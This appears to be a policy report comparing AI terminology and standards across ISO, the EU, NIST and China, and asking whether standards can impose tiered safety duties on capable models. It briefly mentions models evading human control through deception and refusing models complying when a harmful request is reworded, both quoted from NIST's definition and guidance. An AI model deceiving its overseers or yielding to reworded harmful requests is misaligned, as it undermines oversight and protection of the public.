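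In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the group objected that JTC 21 doesn't publish its minutes or its experts' affiliations, and argued that big technology companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire in JTC 21, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It added that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore can't check the questionnaire's result against a list of names and employers.

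In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public should also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). Her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested several ways to do so.

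Her suggestions are not binding, so the minutes may well stay closed. Without them, outsiders can see that EN 18286 is for providers of systems, but they cannot tell whether anyone in JTC 21 proposed defining general-purpose models or setting requirements for them, or who opposed doing so.

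## Comparing the terms used in the United States, China and other standards bodies

Outside ISO and the EU, the term that most directly tied a category of models to danger was the US term "dual-use foundation model". A 2023 executive order defined these models partly by their ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks or to evade human control. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several federal documents had already copied the definition and still contain it. China's standards use the term 大模型 ("large model") and set tests for such models, but apparently no threshold for danger.

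### NIST's general terms

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, has an AI glossary that deliberately doesn't settle what terms mean. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes its goal as making people aware of the "multiple meanings" in use. The glossary has 511 terms with up to five definitions each, and 218 have at least two. The sources range from ISO standards and textbooks to journalism. The glossary is useful for finding out how other people use a term, but a standard that adopted it through a normative reference would leave readers to choose between definitions. NIST's *Glossary* page still describes it as a beta version.

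NIST does have a single definition of "foundation model" in its computer security glossary, taken from a 2025 report on attacks against machine learning. It covers generative AI models trained on "broad data using self-supervised learning" that people can adapt for a variety of tasks. SC 42's draft mentions self-supervised learning only in a note, but NIST makes it part of the definition. A model trained only on protein sequences might qualify under SC 42's draft, which accepts a wide range of tasks in one domain, but it would probably not meet NIST's definition because its training data isn't broad. Both definitions put the small language model and the leading model of 2026 in the same category.

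NIST's Generative AI Profile, which adds advice on generative AI to the agency's voluntary risk management framework, took its definitions from the executive order. NIST published the final version in July 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. A passage in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* defines generative AI as a "class of AI models" that imitate their input data to produce synthetic content. SC 42's draft, by contrast, defines generative AI as research and development. The Profile focuses on generative foundation models rather than narrower generative models, such as a network that draws only faces.

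The Profile also quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the quotation stops just before the part about dangerous capabilities. As quoted, the definition is based only on breadth and size.

### How the "dual-use" definition works

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) gives the definition in full. "Dual-use" usually describes goods with both civilian and military uses. A dual-use foundation model is an AI model that:

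- learned from broad data, generally through self-supervision
- has tens of billions of parameters or more
- can be applied in many different contexts
- performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health or safety, or could do so after easy modification

The definition gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also find and exploit software flaws automatically across many targets, or evade human control through deception.

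One strength of the last condition is that it treats risk as a property of the task and capability as a property of the model. NIST notes that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone", because they also depend on attackers' resources and society's defences. Under this definition, an evaluator can measure how well a model finds software flaws without estimating how likely an attack is. The definition also includes models whose developers have added safeguards against misuse. That makes sense because, as NIST warns in the same document, a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply if the user rewords it.

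The parameter condition works less well because it excludes the 7-billion-parameter model from the test cases, regardless of what that model can do. It also excludes the original Stable Diffusion, an image generator with about a billion parameters, even though NIST lists sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults among the harms its guidelines address. The guidelines describe parameter counts and compute as useful heuristics with "limited precision" and an uncertain relationship to capability.

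The protein-structure model fails the breadth condition too. NIST acknowledges that people can misuse many smaller, domain-specific models, but leaves them out of scope. The leading model of 2026 very probably qualifies. The agent product is a system, so only the model inside it can qualify.

The definition sets a single threshold, with no higher levels. The accompanying guidelines set seven voluntary objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it. These are mainly for the model's initial developer, but the guidelines also suggest steps for cloud providers, app stores and companies that build on the model.

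When a definition is based on capability, a developer may have to test a model to find out whether guidelines on testing apply to it. NIST's guidelines partly address this with "proxy models", which are models already in use that probably have similar capabilities and can provide an early estimate. The problem is small while the guidelines are voluntary, but a binding rule with the same kind of definition would reward developers for not testing their models.

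The executive order avoided the problem in its reporting duties by setting an interim compute threshold. This was generally 10²⁶ operations, the figure California and New York later adopted, but 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower threshold could have covered a large protein model that fell outside the definition of "dual-use foundation model".

### What survived the order

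Revoking the executive order did not change the definition's meaning in the misuse guidelines, which copied it into their own glossary "for the purposes of these guidelines only". The guidelines still appear to be a draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the second version until 15 March 2025. Werner (2024) added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* in March 2026 that the project was still active as of August 2025, but this is weak evidence of its current status.

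The term is also in the title of SP 800-218A, a guide to secure software development that NIST released in July 2024. Its intended readers include producers of AI models and, as a separate group, producers of AI systems that use those models. This distinction is more useful to a standards writer than the term itself, because it identifies the two companies behind a product like the agent in the test cases.

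The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on telecoms policy, builds on the same definition in its report on open models. It uses "open foundation model" to mean a dual-use foundation model with publicly released weights. The small language model has downloadable weights, and most engineers would call it an open foundation model, but it is too small to meet NTIA's definition.

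Federal vocabulary still reflects the concern with dangerous capabilities, but no direct replacement has the same structure as the definition that contained it. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the misuse guidelines, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The next month, the administration's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to evaluate "frontier AI systems" for national security risks. The plan doesn't define that phrase, which is adequate for a policy document, but a standard would need a definition. NIST's 2025 definition of "foundation model" can be cited, but it has no condition about danger.

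### China's "large models"

China published its AI terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, in October 2022, three months after ISO/IEC 22989. "GB/T" marks a national standard as recommended, not compulsory. The Chinese standard's definitions of techniques are often very close to the international ones. For example, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), quotes the standard's definition of a neural network as one or more layers of neurons, joined by connections with adjustable weights, that take input data and produce an output. The definition in ISO/IEC 22989 is nearly identical.

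The glossary also draws on the standard for deep learning and AI computing clusters, but it has no entry for large models or general AI. The term "large model" seems to have entered the national standards in 2025, with the GB/T 45288 series. *GB/T 45288.1-2025* covers general requirements, and its official English title uses "large-scale model".

The Internet Society of China, an industry association, defines "large model" in its *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求* (2025), a standard for large models in government services. The entry gives 大规模深度学习模型 ("large-scale deep learning model") as another name, and the definition begins with training on a large amount of data. The name describes a model's size and technique, while "foundation model" describes its role as a base that others can build on. The two terms cover many of the same models, but a translator should compare the full definitions before treating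 them as equivalent. A standards writer should also check Part 1 of GB/T 45288 for any minimum number of parameters.

Part 2 of the series, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), measures what models can do. Its contents list shows about seven pages of metrics for understanding and three for generation. Neither heading suggests a test for dangerous capabilities, and a score on these metrics doesn't by itself change a model's category. *GB/T 45288.3-2025* assesses the maturity of "service capability". Its title suggests that it grades the service around a model, so a well-run service using a small language model could presumably outrank a badly run one using a leading model.

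The government-services standard uses these terms in its requirements for producing, operating and securing large models in government. It has dated normative references to GB/T 41867 and two parts of GB/T 45288. Suppliers can use it to assess themselves, and public bodies can use it to set demands for suppliers. Those demands depend on where the model is used rather than how close it is to the frontier.

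Terms vary even within one organisation. Another 2025 standard from the Internet Society of China, *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法*, uses 大规模预训练模型 ("large-scale pre-trained model"). Unlike "large model", this term refers to a training method.

The natural Chinese translation of the EU's term "general-purpose AI model" is 通用人工智能模型. This adds "model" to 通用人工智能 (literally "general-use artificial intelligence"), the usual Chinese term for "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). A Chinese reader could therefore take the AI Act's rules for ordinary general-purpose models to be about AGI. ISO makes this confusion more likely by using "AGI" as a synonym for "general AI".

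China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (人工智能安全治理框架, September 2025) comes closest to addressing severe risk, though it is guidance, not a terminology standard. The word 安全 in its title means both "safety" and "security". The framework covers the risk that people will use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, and the risk of losing control of advanced systems. It also proposes grading risks by the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The grade therefore doesn't give the model itself a fixed category, since the same leading model could receive a low grade as a writing aid and a high one in a power station.

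### The transatlantic glossary and the OECD

The EU and the United States also produced a joint glossary through their Trade and Technology Council. The second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* (April 2024) takes its definition of "AI system" from the OECD. It defines a "model" as a core component of an AI system that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs, a definition based partly on OECD work.

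This definition fits a language model better than ISO's "representation", because it describes what the component does. It also places the model inside the system, which the 2022 ISO entry for "model" does not. But it covers both a spam filter's classifier and the leading model of 2026. The glossary's entry for "large language model" refers to "extremely large textual datasets", possibly several terabytes in size, but sets no minimum.

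### The terms compared

| Term and source | Object | Boundary | Levels | Attached provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model (NIST, 2025) | Model | Broad data, self-supervised learning and adaptability | None | None in the glossary |
| Generative AI (NIST's Generative AI Profile) | Class of models | Imitates input data to produce synthetic content | None | Voluntary advice, mainly for generative foundation models |
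| Dual-use foundation model (NIST's misuse guidelines) | Model | Breadth, at least tens of billions of parameters, and high performance on dangerous tasks | One threshold | Seven voluntary objectives |
| Open foundation model (NTIA) | Model | A dual-use foundation model with public weights | The same threshold | None; a term for policy analysis |
| Model (EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council) | Component of a system | Makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs | None | None |
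| 大模型, "large model" (GB/T 45288 series) | Model | Deep learning and a large amount of training data, as far as the opening of the related definition shows | Scores for ability and, apparently, grades for services | Recommended requirements and tests |
| Risk grades (AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0) | AI in a particular use | Application, level of intelligence and scale | Several grades of risk | Guidance |

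### What is known about national positions

The documents provide far too little evidence to conclude that SC 42's broad draft definition of "foundation model" was a compromise between rival governments.

The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2023, defined 65 terms and left 41 "pending", including "foundation models", "generative artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence", "risk", "harm" and "misuse". The experts said that laws or other official processes were already settling these definitions and that they didn't want to interfere.

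Some terms came off the list once official texts were available, and by the second edition the experts could use the AI Act for "deep fake" and "training data". That edition still did not define "foundation model" or "generative AI", and the experts had set aside public comments about pending terms. As a result, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council defined a "prompt" as an input to a "generative AI system" without defining "generative AI system".

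By then the EU's official term was "general-purpose AI model", with a higher tier for systemic risk, while the US order used "dual-use foundation model". A shared definition would have had to differ from at least one of them, which probably made agreement harder. The documented reason for the omission, however, is legal timing, and neither edition records a dispute over what a foundation model is.

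The public record contains only fragments about countries' positions within SC 42. The United Kingdom's objection concerning ISO/IEC 42102, the planned standard on describing AI capabilities, was about a publication date. Japan's documented disagreements over general AI took place within its own translation committee. Neither shows a country opposing levels of capability. China's standards do not show that its delegation would oppose a definition based on danger, and China has proposed such a definition in another setting. Its 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons, which CISS quotes, defines an "unacceptable" weapon by features such as the impossibility of stopping it and an ability to evolve beyond human expectations.

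We can make reasonable guesses about what delegations want, but these guesses are not evidence of a vote or a proposal. European delegations have an incentive to keep the ISO text compatible with the AI Act, because JTC 21 may build on international terms only if they are consistent with the Act. American companies might prefer a term that doesn't automatically subject a model to stricter rules. Chinese experts might want a definition that fits their existing large-model standards.

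### The simpler explanation

Consensus drafting could produce the same broad wording without any conflict over safety. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a draft at the enquiry stage needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count. If SC 42's 49 participating countries all voted and nobody else did, 13 valid objections would stop a draft.

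Adding a condition on compute, size or capabilities to the definition of "foundation model" would give some delegations a technical reason to object. A minimum of 10²⁵ operations would match the EU's presumption but not the American states' threshold. A minimum number of parameters would exclude small models that many engineers already call foundation models. A condition about weapons or cyberattacks would require agreement on which capabilities count. The phrase "a wide range of tasks" leaves every delegation free to add its own condition later. A committee could therefore choose this broad definition even if all its experts took dangerous capabilities seriously.

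The transatlantic glossary supports this explanation, because only two parties had to agree and both wanted closer alignment, yet they still postponed the term. Technical vocabulary has been much easier to share. The ISO standard, the Chinese standard and the transatlantic glossary all contain nearly the same sentence about layers of neurons and adjustable weights, probably because no company's legal duties depend on what counts as a neural network.

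National disagreement may still have played a part, since a contested negotiation could also end in broad wording. The comments from the 2025 ballot on the generative AI amendment could help readers tell which explanation is right, which they can't do from the final text alone. ISO's comment form records which national body asked for a change, its reasons, its proposed wording and the committee's response. These forms normally circulate only within the committees, so a reader who wants to know whether anyone proposed capability levels would have to ask a member of their national committee, such as ANSI's in the United States or BSI's in Britain.

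## Working out what a later standard can require without these categories

A standard can cover general-purpose models without a special category for them. ISO/IEC 42001 already does, and several developers of large models hold certificates under it. A committee that wants stricter duties for more capable models must define which models those are, but it can do that in its own standard instead of waiting for ISO/IEC 22989. In Europe, the bigger obstacle has been the lack of a request from the Commission.

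### The argument from missing terms

Later standards take their terms from ISO/IEC 22989, and a requirement can apply only to the people and things it identifies. By this argument, later standards can't set requirements for general-purpose models or levels of capability if ISO/IEC 22989 has no terms for them.

A committee can identify something without a term from the vocabulary, because a requirement can describe its object in ordinary words. The missing term matters to the extent that it makes the requirement harder to write or less consistent.

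One way to work out what a later standard can require without these categories is to draft some requirements and see what goes wrong. Each requirement needs an addressee (the company that owes the duty) and a trigger (the condition that makes the duty apply). If the trigger is a matter of degree, the requirement also needs a threshold that different people would measure in the same way. An outside auditor needs a common basis for deciding whether the company has done enough.

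### How three existing standards use the vocabulary

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets requirements for the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to control its AI work. A company can have an outside body audit and certify it. Two other SC 42 standards contain only guidance. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), covers managing risk. ISO/IEC 42005, whose British edition is BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers assessing how a system affects people and society.

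| Standard | Type | Version of ISO/IEC 22989 it cites | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements, plus 38 controls that a company can leave out if it gives reasons | The 2022 edition | Organisations that provide or use products or services that use AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance | The 2022 edition | Organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI products, systems and services |
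| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance | The latest edition, including amendments | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems |

When SC 42 publishes the generative AI amendment, "foundation model" will therefore become a defined term for ISO/IEC 42005 but not for the other two. Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 adopts the terms in "ISO/IEC 22989" without giving a year, but its list of normative references names the 2022 edition, so that edition should apply without the amendment. On the usual five-year cycle, SC 42 would review ISO/IEC 42001 around the end of 2028.

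Even for ISO/IEC 42005, the new term will probably change little at first, because a definition matters only where a provision uses the term. ISO/IEC 42001 never refers to foundation, general-purpose or frontier models. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its full text unchanged. The text treats models as parts of a system, listing them among the tools for building one and the things a company can buy from a supplier, and mentioning them in a warning about "model stealing".

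ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to consider the "intended purpose" of its AI systems and determine its role in relation to them. A note lists the roles from clause 5.19 of the vocabulary, which don't separate model developers from product makers. ISO/IEC 23894 addresses a model developer's situation a little more directly. It advises companies that develop "system components", as well as those that develop whole systems, to monitor the field for failures and new research. It also advises developers to track what others do with their systems, but notes that contracts may limit what they can learn.

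### Provision 1: test the model before release

Suppose a committee wants a new standard to include three provisions: developers should test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, protect it more strongly once its capabilities pass some level, and tell the companies that build on it what the tests found. The examples involve two companies, one that trains the leading 2026 model and another that sells the agent product built on it.

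The committee could write the testing provision in three ways:

In the 2022 terms, a requirement could read, "An AI producer shall evaluate each machine learning model for dangerous capabilities before deployment." In the amendment's terms, it could read, "The developer of a foundation model shall evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities before making it available to others." In the AI Act's terms, it could read, "The provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk shall evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities before placing it on the market."

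The 2022 version doesn't make clear who must comply, and it sets so few conditions that it applies to anyone who fits a trend line to sales figures. Both companies in the example could be "AI producers", so each could argue that the other should do the testing. The committee could replace "machine learning model" with "general AI system", but a company that publishes only a file of weights would then have no obligations. Any other developer could claim exemption by citing clause 5.2, which classes all current systems as narrow.

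The amendment version identifies the right company and the right object. It also covers the 7-billion-parameter model and perhaps some weather models, which may be acceptable if a short test is enough for a weak model. But it fails as a basis for an audit. Suppose one developer asks its model 50 multiple-choice questions about biology, while another pays specialists to spend a month trying to plan an attack with its model. Both have evaluated their models for dangerous capabilities, and the provision gives the auditor no grounds to reject the 50 questions.

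The AI Act version has a narrower and mostly checkable trigger, because it starts from training compute. But it leaves the auditor with the same problem, because the Act requires providers to evaluate these models according to "standardised protocols" and no harmonised standard contains any. The Act's terms would also need editing for international use. Its definition of systemic risk refers to the EU market, so a Brazilian developer with no European customers couldn't sensibly apply it.

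### Provision 2: protect more capable models more strongly

In the 2022 terms, a security requirement could read, "An AI producer shall apply enhanced security controls to any general AI system that performs above a satisfactory level." In the amendment's terms, it could read, "The developer of a foundation model shall apply enhanced security controls to the model's weights if its capabilities exceed [level]." In the AI Act's terms, it could read, "The provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk shall apply enhanced security controls to the model's weights."

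The requirement to protect model weights from theft is the hardest of the three to write. In the 2022 version, "satisfactory" has no measurable meaning, and the duty doesn't cover the weights themselves because "general AI" applies only to a working system.

The amendment version protects the weights but leaves the level blank. The committee could fill in an amount of training compute, but it would then also have to write the counting rules, because the draft amendment doesn't define training compute. Those rules can determine the result, as the earlier synthetic data example showed.

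The AI Act version supplies only one level. The 405-billion-parameter model from the section on legal definitions and the leading model of 2026 are both presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though the newer model is far stronger. A committee that wanted to require ordinary protection for the older model and military-grade protection for the newer one would have no term to distinguish them. The Code of Practice's tiers don't help, because each developer defines its own.

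The Act's definition excludes models still in development, so on a literal reading, the provision wouldn't yet apply if someone stole the finished weights a week before launch. New York's definition of "frontier developer" suits this kind of duty better because it includes a company that has started to train a frontier model.

### Provision 3: tell the companies that build on the model

In the 2022 terms, a requirement to share evaluation results could read, "An AI producer shall give its evaluation results to AI system integrators." In the amendment's terms, it could read, "The developer of a foundation model shall give its evaluation results to organisations that build AI systems with the model." In the AI Act's terms, it could read, "The provider of a general-purpose AI model shall give its evaluation results to downstream providers."

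The 2022 vocabulary works best here. One of its roles is "AI system integrator", which fits the seller of the agent product. The seller could also be a producer, so the roles overlap, but most readers would understand who has to tell whom.

The amendment and AI Act versions are even clearer. Both need a small change for downloadable models, such as replacing "give" with "make available", because a developer that publishes its weights doesn't know who is building with them.

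None of the versions needs a level of capability, but they lack an agreed definition of what the results must contain. A developer could send its customers one sentence stating that the model had passed, and an auditor could confirm only that they received it. Requiring full results would also be a problem, because they might include the prompts that got the model to help with a weapon. The provision would have to list what a developer must disclose and what it may withhold.

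### What goes wrong in each draft

| Provision | 2022 terms | Amendment terms | AI Act terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Unclear addressee, and a trigger that covers almost everything | Clear addressee; no common basis for an auditor | Clear addressee and trigger; no common basis for an auditor |
| Stronger security | No measurable level, and it protects the system, not the weights | No level | One level, with nothing above it; doesn't clearly apply before launch |
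| Tell builders | Overlapping roles, but workable | Works, once it allows for downloadable models; no agreed content | The same |

The amendment would fix most of the problems with addressees and objects, but none of the problems with levels. No vocabulary can give the auditor a basis for judging the tests, because even a perfect definition of "dangerous capability" wouldn't settle whether 50 questions are enough. For that, a committee needs a standard test method that specifies the number of tasks, a scoring rule and a minimum amount of effort to get the best performance out of the model.

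### Reply: a standard can define its own terms

Committees often add their own definitions to a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 adds 26 to the ones it takes from the vocabulary. SC 42 could have added one for general-purpose models too, and would only have needed to agree on it.

However, local definitions can give the same term different meanings in different standards. SC 42 has already defined "AI system impact assessment" twice, in standards published 17 months apart. In ISO/IEC 42001, it is a process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the effects on people and society. In the BSI edition of ISO/IEC 42005, it is a process in which the organisation considers those effects. A company that thinks about how its chatbot affects teenagers and then does nothing has carried out an impact assessment under the ISO/IEC 42005 definition, but arguably not under the ISO/IEC 42001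 definition.

"Risk" has caused similar trouble for longer. According to a note in ISO/IEC's risk guidance, international standards define the word in "significantly different" ways, which often confuses people trying to follow them. ISO/IEC 42001 gives its own definition but also lets each company adopt a view of risk that suits its sector, including one from a safety guide that uses the word differently.

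If three committees each wrote their own definition of "highly capable model", a developer might have to apply three tests to one model and could get three answers. That would be inconvenient and would make certificates hard to compare, but it does not follow that a standard cannot set the requirement at all.

### Reply: a general risk process already covers these models

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't need a category for general-purpose models because it requires a company to look for risks in whatever AI it has. That process could produce all three provisions.

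Suppose the developer of the leading model is worried that someone could use it to make a biological weapon. Under the requirements in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, it would work through the problem roughly like this:

1. It sets criteria for which risks are acceptable.
2. It assesses the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, including those of foreseeable misuse.
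3. It chooses controls, compares them with the 38 in Annex A, and justifies any that it leaves out.
4. Managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

The accompanying guidance recommends evaluating "AI system components" as well as the whole system, which would include the model. It also recommends setting release criteria and meeting them before deployment. It suggests that a company can treat a risk by giving its customers information so that they can manage their part of it.

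The process has a clear advantage over every category in the previous sections because it doesn't depend on breadth. A company that develops a powerful protein-structure model would also have to consider misuse, even though the model is neither general-purpose under the AI Act nor a frontier model under California law.

This approach is weak because the company makes the important decisions itself. A second developer with an equally capable model could identify the same risk, rate it as unlikely, and have a manager accept it. An auditor can check that the assessment took place, considered effects on society and foreseeable misuse, and used a method that gives consistent results when repeated. The auditor would have good reason to object if the developer had ignored biological misuse altogether. But the standard sets no minimum that the auditor can hold the company to, so both developers could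 get certificates even though only one tested its model properly.

The company also decides which parts of its work the management system covers. It must write this scope down and take account of outside pressures and other people's requirements, but in principle it could include its office chatbot and leave out the laboratory that trains its models.

ISO/IEC 23894 advises companies to treat risks "according to the level of risk". Each organisation measures that level against its own criteria, so a "high" risk in one company may be "medium" in another, and the standard does not supply the missing scale. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation, because each company picks its own performance measure and the value it wants to reach. The guidance's worked example of a performance target is the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error into one number. That score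 suits the spam filter, but it is little help in judging whether a general model can plan a cyberattack.

The duty to inform is weaker here than in provision 3, because much of it falls on the buyer. A company should make sure that its suppliers send adequate documentation and require them to correct components that don't meet its standards. A car maker can do that with a parts supplier, but a small company that rents a leading model on standard terms has little power to insist.

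### Reply: mandates decide what standards contain

On this view, terminology matters less than who asks for a standard and what they want from it. A committee will find or invent the terms it needs if its instructions are clear, but it won't write the requirement without clear instructions, however good the vocabulary is.

California and New York had no ISO definition of "frontier model" to borrow, so their legislatures wrote their own. A legislature can adopt a definition by majority vote, but SC 42 needs broad agreement among dozens of national bodies, so a term that is already agreed is more valuable to SC 42.

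The US federal government's "dual-use foundation model" category remained in use after the executive order that created it ended, but the reporting duties lost their basis. Only voluntary advice is still attached to the term.

### What AI developers' certificates cover

If a missing category kept general-purpose models out of a standard, their developers should have trouble getting certified. They haven't.

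Google Cloud was early to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which Manfra (2024) announced in December 2024 in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, the certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. These are products and services, although Google also develops the models behind them.

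Anthropic (2025) announced a certificate for its "AI management system" the following month. Schellman Compliance, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued it. Neither the announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the exact scope. In a support article, Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. The company keeps the certificate on its Trust Center, which is the place to check whether the scope includes model training.

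Microsoft has a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, which run at least partly on other companies' models. IBM's certificate applies instead to a family of models, the openly licensed Granite language models. IBM and its certifier identified these models by brand name, so they didn't need a category for them.

OpenAI may be an exception. Neither its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, nor its *Trust Portal* lists ISO/IEC 42001, although both list ISO certificates for information security and privacy. OpenAI could still hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its competitors have been certified, so the vocabulary is unlikely to be the reason for the omission.

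These certificates are strong evidence that a standard can cover general-purpose models without naming them. IBM's is the clearest case because the certifier accepted a model family on its own, which fits awkwardly with a scope clause about products and services that use AI systems.

The certificates are much weaker evidence about safety testing. Google Cloud points out that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A customer comparing certificates will see the same standard number for an office assistant, a set of openly licensed business models and one of the world's leading AI developers. The number doesn't indicate how capable the models are or which dangerous abilities each company tested for.

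Anthropic's stricter rules for more capable models come from its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the certification as building on that policy and other existing work. The certificate may give some assurance that the company follows its internal processes, but another developer could get one with a much weaker scaling policy or none.

A customer who wants to know more should ask for the scope statement, which lists the products and activities the management system covers, and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company uses and its reasons for leaving others out. A customer who cares about dangerous capabilities should look at what the company wrote for control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation, and ask to see the company's release criteria.

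### What the EU's experience adds

The EU, by contrast, has had legal categories for these models since 2024 but still has no harmonised standard for them, and JTC 21 has had no mandate to write one.

Defining a category isn't enough to produce a standard. The EU is an imperfect test, because the old scope of the request and JTC 21's backlog probably also contributed to the lack of one. If the Commission does ask for a model standard, the legal definitions will save the drafters a good deal of argument about whom it applies to.

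The categories are also used outside standards. The Act's stricter duties and the safety chapter of the Code of Practice both depend on the higher category, and only the technical detail lacks a standard.

ISO/IEC 42001 has also become a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, according to its Slovenian catalogue entry. Adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A developer in Europe can therefore be certified under a European standard for AI management and still have no harmonised standard for its duties as a model provider.

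### Where a category is needed

A standard can provide basic coverage of general-purpose and foundation models without defining either category. A committee can address "any organisation that trains a model and makes it available for others to build on", or let the company describe what the standard is being applied to, as in IBM's certificate. The amendment's definition of "foundation model" would make such provisions shorter and more consistent, and would help most in separating the developer's duties from the product maker's.

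Stricter duties for more capable models require a dividing line. Each company can draw its own, as the Code of Practice and ISO/IEC 42001 both allow, but then nobody can compare two companies or require the same protection from both. For a duty to apply equally to all companies, the line has to be in a text they all use. That text could be the new standard, so SC 42's decision to leave levels out of the vocabulary makes such duties harder to write but doesn't rule them out.

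A dividing line still leads to a requirement only if some body has the authority and the wish to write one. The evidence is consistent but comes from only a few cases. American states wrote duties without an official vocabulary, and the EU did not ask for the standard even though it had the vocabulary.

The committee in the example could therefore write the first and third provisions now, copying the draft definition of "foundation model" into its own clause 3. Before an auditor could make much use of them, the first would need a test method and the third would need a list of required contents. For the second, the committee would have to choose a level of capability and defend it to delegations whose governments already use different thresholds.

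## Drafting a definition that a safety requirement can use

A workable approach is to define two categories of model, one by training compute and one by test results, and to keep the thresholds for both in a document that experts can update quickly. Training compute then determines which developers have to test their models, and the test results determine how strongly they have to protect those models. Using both thresholds helps because each would fail on its own within a few years, but in a different way.

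### Define the model, and fix what it may use in a test

Sun and colleagues propose defining an AI model as trained parameters and their architecture, and an AI system as one or more models, an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. These definitions let a drafter classify most components. The system prompt, the database a chatbot searches and the temperature setting are outside the model. A fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra trained parameters attached to a base model, is inside it. Safety filters are less clear, because Sun and colleagues' test counts some trained filters as part of the model, while their later discussion treats filters as part of the system. A drafter should say whether developers must test a model with its filters on, off or both.

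A developer's duties should attach to the model, since its weights are what a thief would steal and other companies build on. But what a model can do also depends on the software around it. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, give web search and calculators as examples of tools that let a model do things it otherwise couldn't. They recommend specifying the tools before a test and giving every model the same ones. Otherwise, whether the same weights meet a definition could depend on which laboratory tests them.

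The seller of the agent product needs separate duties that attach to the system. These should probably depend on what the agent can access, such as a bank account or a code interpreter. Intended purpose is a poor trigger for these duties because, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns, it can be hard to discern for general-purpose and agentic systems.

### Decide whether the line should rise or fall

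A threshold can identify the strongest models of the day or every model with a particular dangerous ability. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that these aims require updating the threshold in opposite directions, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold that tracks the strongest models would have to rise from 10²⁶ operations to about 2 × 10²⁷ in two years. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. If they reduced it by two-thirds a year (an invented rate), a threshold tied to that ability would have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 10²⁵ over the same period.

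Erben and colleagues recommend a compute threshold that tracks the 10 to 20 strongest models. They would raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ floating-point operations and review it twice a year. They would rely on the Commission to designate dangerous smaller models individually.

### Training compute

A compute threshold is the only boundary in this comparison that a developer can apply before training. Outsiders can also check it by estimating compute from either the hardware used or the model's size and training data. The two estimates usually agree within a factor of two, and the difference matters only for models near the threshold. A spending threshold would be harder to maintain because the price of computation falls by about a quarter each year.

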